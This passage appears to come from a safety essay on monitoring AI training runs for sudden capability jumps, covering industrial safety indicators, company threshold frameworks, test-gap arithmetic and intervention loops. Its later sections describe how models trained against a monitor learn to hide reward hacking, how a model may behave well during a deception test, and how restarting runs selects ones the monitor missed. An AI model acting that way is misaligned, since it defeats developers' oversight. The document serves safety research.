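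Safety guidance now advises companies to track the barriers that prevent a disaster. HSG254, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard. For a high-level alarm, the leading indicator might be the share of scheduled tests carried out on time, and the lagging indicator the number of times the alarm failed when needed. The American Petroleum Institute's RP 754 arranges indicators in four tiers, from serious leaks at the top to everyday maintenance and training at the bottom. Near misses, such as a pressure reading beyond its safe limit, are in the third tier.

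A smooth loss curve is the training-run equivalent of a low injury rate, and it can hide a jump in a single skill. A developer could also apply paired indicators to the monitor itself, by regularly checking that it still detects circuits in runs where they are known to form and by recording every jump it missed.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies already have written plans of this kind, based on how models behave. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay development if necessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed versions by December 2024.

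The thresholds that Karnofsky quotes from the three companies all describe what a model could help someone do, such as develop a biological weapon, and none mentions an internal signal. OpenAI's decision to tighten security around Astra also followed tests of what the model could do.

The first versions of the frameworks set the timing of tests by effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods. Within one run, this grows roughly in line with the number of steps. For a 90-day run with a final test at the end, the intervals would allow the following gaps:

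| First version of the framework | Test after each increase of | Longest gap before the final test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 45 days |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 68 days |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 75 days |

All three companies have since revised these documents, but the arithmetic applies to any rule based on multiples of compute. The number of days between tests grows as the run goes on, so most of a run can pass between its last two tests.

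Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, acting while a model is still some distance below the dangerous level. This works if performance rises steadily. If the score stays near zero and then jumps, a lower threshold on the same test gives no extra warning, so the margin has to come from an easier test.

Karnofsky proposes designing such tests by starting with a "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous capability that a company could practically run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Researchers then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails these is unlikely to pass the limit eval, so the company can skip it. If a model passes the limit eval, the company has no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous capability,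 and Karnofsky argues that the company should act as if the model may well have it.

In this system, an internal alarm could be one more reason to run the harder tests early, which would be especially useful in the long gaps between scheduled tests. The absence of an alarm could not replace a simple test as grounds for skipping the harder ones, because it is reassuring only if the signal being tracked is necessary for the capability.

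The warning levels proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology start even later. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 already includes isolated incidents in models that people are using.

### A loop from monitoring to intervention

Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could act on a signal while training is still under way:

1. **Monitor** a measure of the capability, or of the mechanism behind it, at successive checkpoints.
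2. **Define** in advance the acceptable range and the response if the measure leaves it.
3. **Intervene** when that happens, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. **Re-evaluate** the model to check that the capability has gone and does not come back later in training.

No published system runs the whole process from alarm to decision at scale. Persona vectors come closest. In fine-tuning, a developer can use them to chart a trait, screen the training data for examples that would strengthen it, and steer the model's internal activity during training to limit the change.

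The intervention step is the hardest to carry out for a capability. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the same training may only postpone the jump. Removing the relevant data can work. Deep Ignorance removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was hard to add by fine-tuning afterwards. But Deep Ignorance filtered the data before training began, and a developer who responds to an alarm halfway through a run has a model that has already learned from unfiltered data.

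Interventions can also have side effects, so the last step should cover more than the original capability. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the remaining information about others. Changing the data would also require restarting the control chart.

### The objection that nobody could read the warning

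*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warning signs are useless to people who do not understand them or will not act on them. Its main example is OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said that the hull might fail, the company pointed to its sensors for strain and cracking sounds.

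In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, since the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise dives with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more dives before the hull imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

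The site argues that AI developers are in a similar position, because they have no theory of which internal changes are dangerous and an optimist can always explain a warning away. The base-rate arithmetic supports the second point. If 73% of alarms are false, someone who dismisses every alarm will usually be right, and will look more reliable after each false one. As the site notes, being right most of the time is not good enough when a single failure is lethal.

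An alarm that is easy to run can still be useful without a full theory behind it if it only triggers a closer test. Doctors use screening tests this way without knowing exactly what caused each abnormal result. They need a record of how often such results turn out to matter, and a better test to follow. OceanGate's case fits this pattern fairly well. A closer inspection was possible, and the company's own director had asked for one, but no rule obliged the company to stop diving after an abnormal reading.

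The reply depends on how reliable the closer test is. To test for cyberattack skills, a developer can put the model on a simulated network and see whether it breaks in. When the test is for a tendency to deceive developers, a model that recognises it may behave well until it is over, so a negative result is little reassurance. The objection is therefore much stronger for hidden intentions than for skills that a model can demonstrate. In both cases, the alarm also has to come early enough for the developer to finish the test.

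Better statistics cannot make a company willing to act on an alarm. Agreeing in advance on a rule for how to respond helps, because the people who set the rule do not yet know whose project it will delay. But a company that writes its own rule can change it, and outside reviewers could enforce it only if they could see the control chart.

### When developers train against the signal

A useful signal may stop working once training directly influences it. If a developer penalizes reward hacks that a monitor detects, the model can earn a higher reward by hacking less or by hacking in ways the monitor misses. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of training taught models to hide their hacking, and give this as a reason to predict the problem before training instead.

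Internal signals carry the same risk. Training that penalises activity along a persona vector could remove the trait or only move its representation to another direction, and the chart would look normal in either case. Preventative steering also changes the activity that the chart measures, although it does not use the vector as a penalty, so the developer needs to check the model's behaviour separately.

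Developers can cause the problem without changing the training objective. Suppose a recipe always produces a dangerous capability and the monitor catches 90% of such runs. A developer who restarts with a new seed after each alarm will need ten attempts on average to get a run with no alarm. The restarts only select a run that the monitor missed, and the resulting model still has the capability.

To guard against this, a developer could keep some signals out of every training and selection decision and use them only to check the final model. The developer should also keep a record of every alarm from abandoned runs, since nine alarms followed by one run without an alarm are strong evidence about the recipe.
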